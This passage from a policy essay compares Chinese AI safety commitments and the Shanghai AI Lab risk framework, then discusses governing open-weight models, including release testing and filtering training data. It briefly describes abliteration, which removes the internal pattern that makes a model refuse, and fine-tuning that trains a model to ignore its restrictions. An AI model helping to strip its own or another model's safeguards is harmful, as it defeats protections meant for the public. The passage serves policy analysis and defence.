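In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments organised by a government-affiliated research academy. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) compares these with the Seoul text. The companies agreed to manage risk throughout a model's development and use, and to define "realistic safety risk baselines". These baselines resemble the thresholds promised at Seoul, but the word "realistic" leaves each company a lot of discretion in setting them.

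The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It covers cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, much as Western frameworks do. It sets a "red line" for intolerable risk and a "yellow line" for early warning, and a model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards.

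The laboratory also tested a range of leading models against the framework. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. So Chinese researchers share many of the concerns behind Western frameworks and have a method for acting on them. But the framework is a template and doesn't oblige DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company to adopt it.

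The Chinese government can press these companies much more effectively than a foreign summit can. Since 2023 China has required developers to register public generative AI services and assess their security before launch. These assessments mostly cover content the state prohibits. If regulators added the Shanghai framework's tests for biological weapons, a developer that failed them could lose access to its home market. Foreign governments have some influence over companies that sell abroad. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market.

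### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have released them too. Once people have copies, the developer can't block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. Users can also train the model to ignore its restrictions. A simple method called abliteration finds and removes the pattern inside the model that leads it to refuse requests.

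The Paris Call shows how little governments have asked of these developers. Signatories "acknowledge the risk" from abliteration and the importance of addressing it while preserving open models' benefits for research and innovation, but they don't promise any particular safeguard. The promise about shutdown covers only models within a developer's control, so it excludes every downloaded copy.

Pressure on an open-weight developer has to work before release. A government, investor or customer could require the developer to test its model with the safeguards removed, since attackers will remove them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, after postponing the release the month before to allow more safety testing. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High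 threshold. The gpt-oss release shows that a developer can test for the worst case without giving up open release.

If a model fails such a test, the developer can leave dangerous material out of its training data. In 2025 researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for several small models. The models kept their general ability and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subjects. But a user can still give the model the missing information in a prompt, and the method is unproven for a frontier model, which might be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

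Websites that host models could enforce such requirements. Developers release open models partly to win users and prestige, and most people download them from a few well-known sites. Hugging Face, the best known, signed the Paris Call. It could refuse to list a powerful model until the developer had published test results with the safeguards removed, and it could take down altered copies. A determined attacker would still find the model elsewhere, but the developer would reach fewer ordinary users, which gives it a reason to run the tests.
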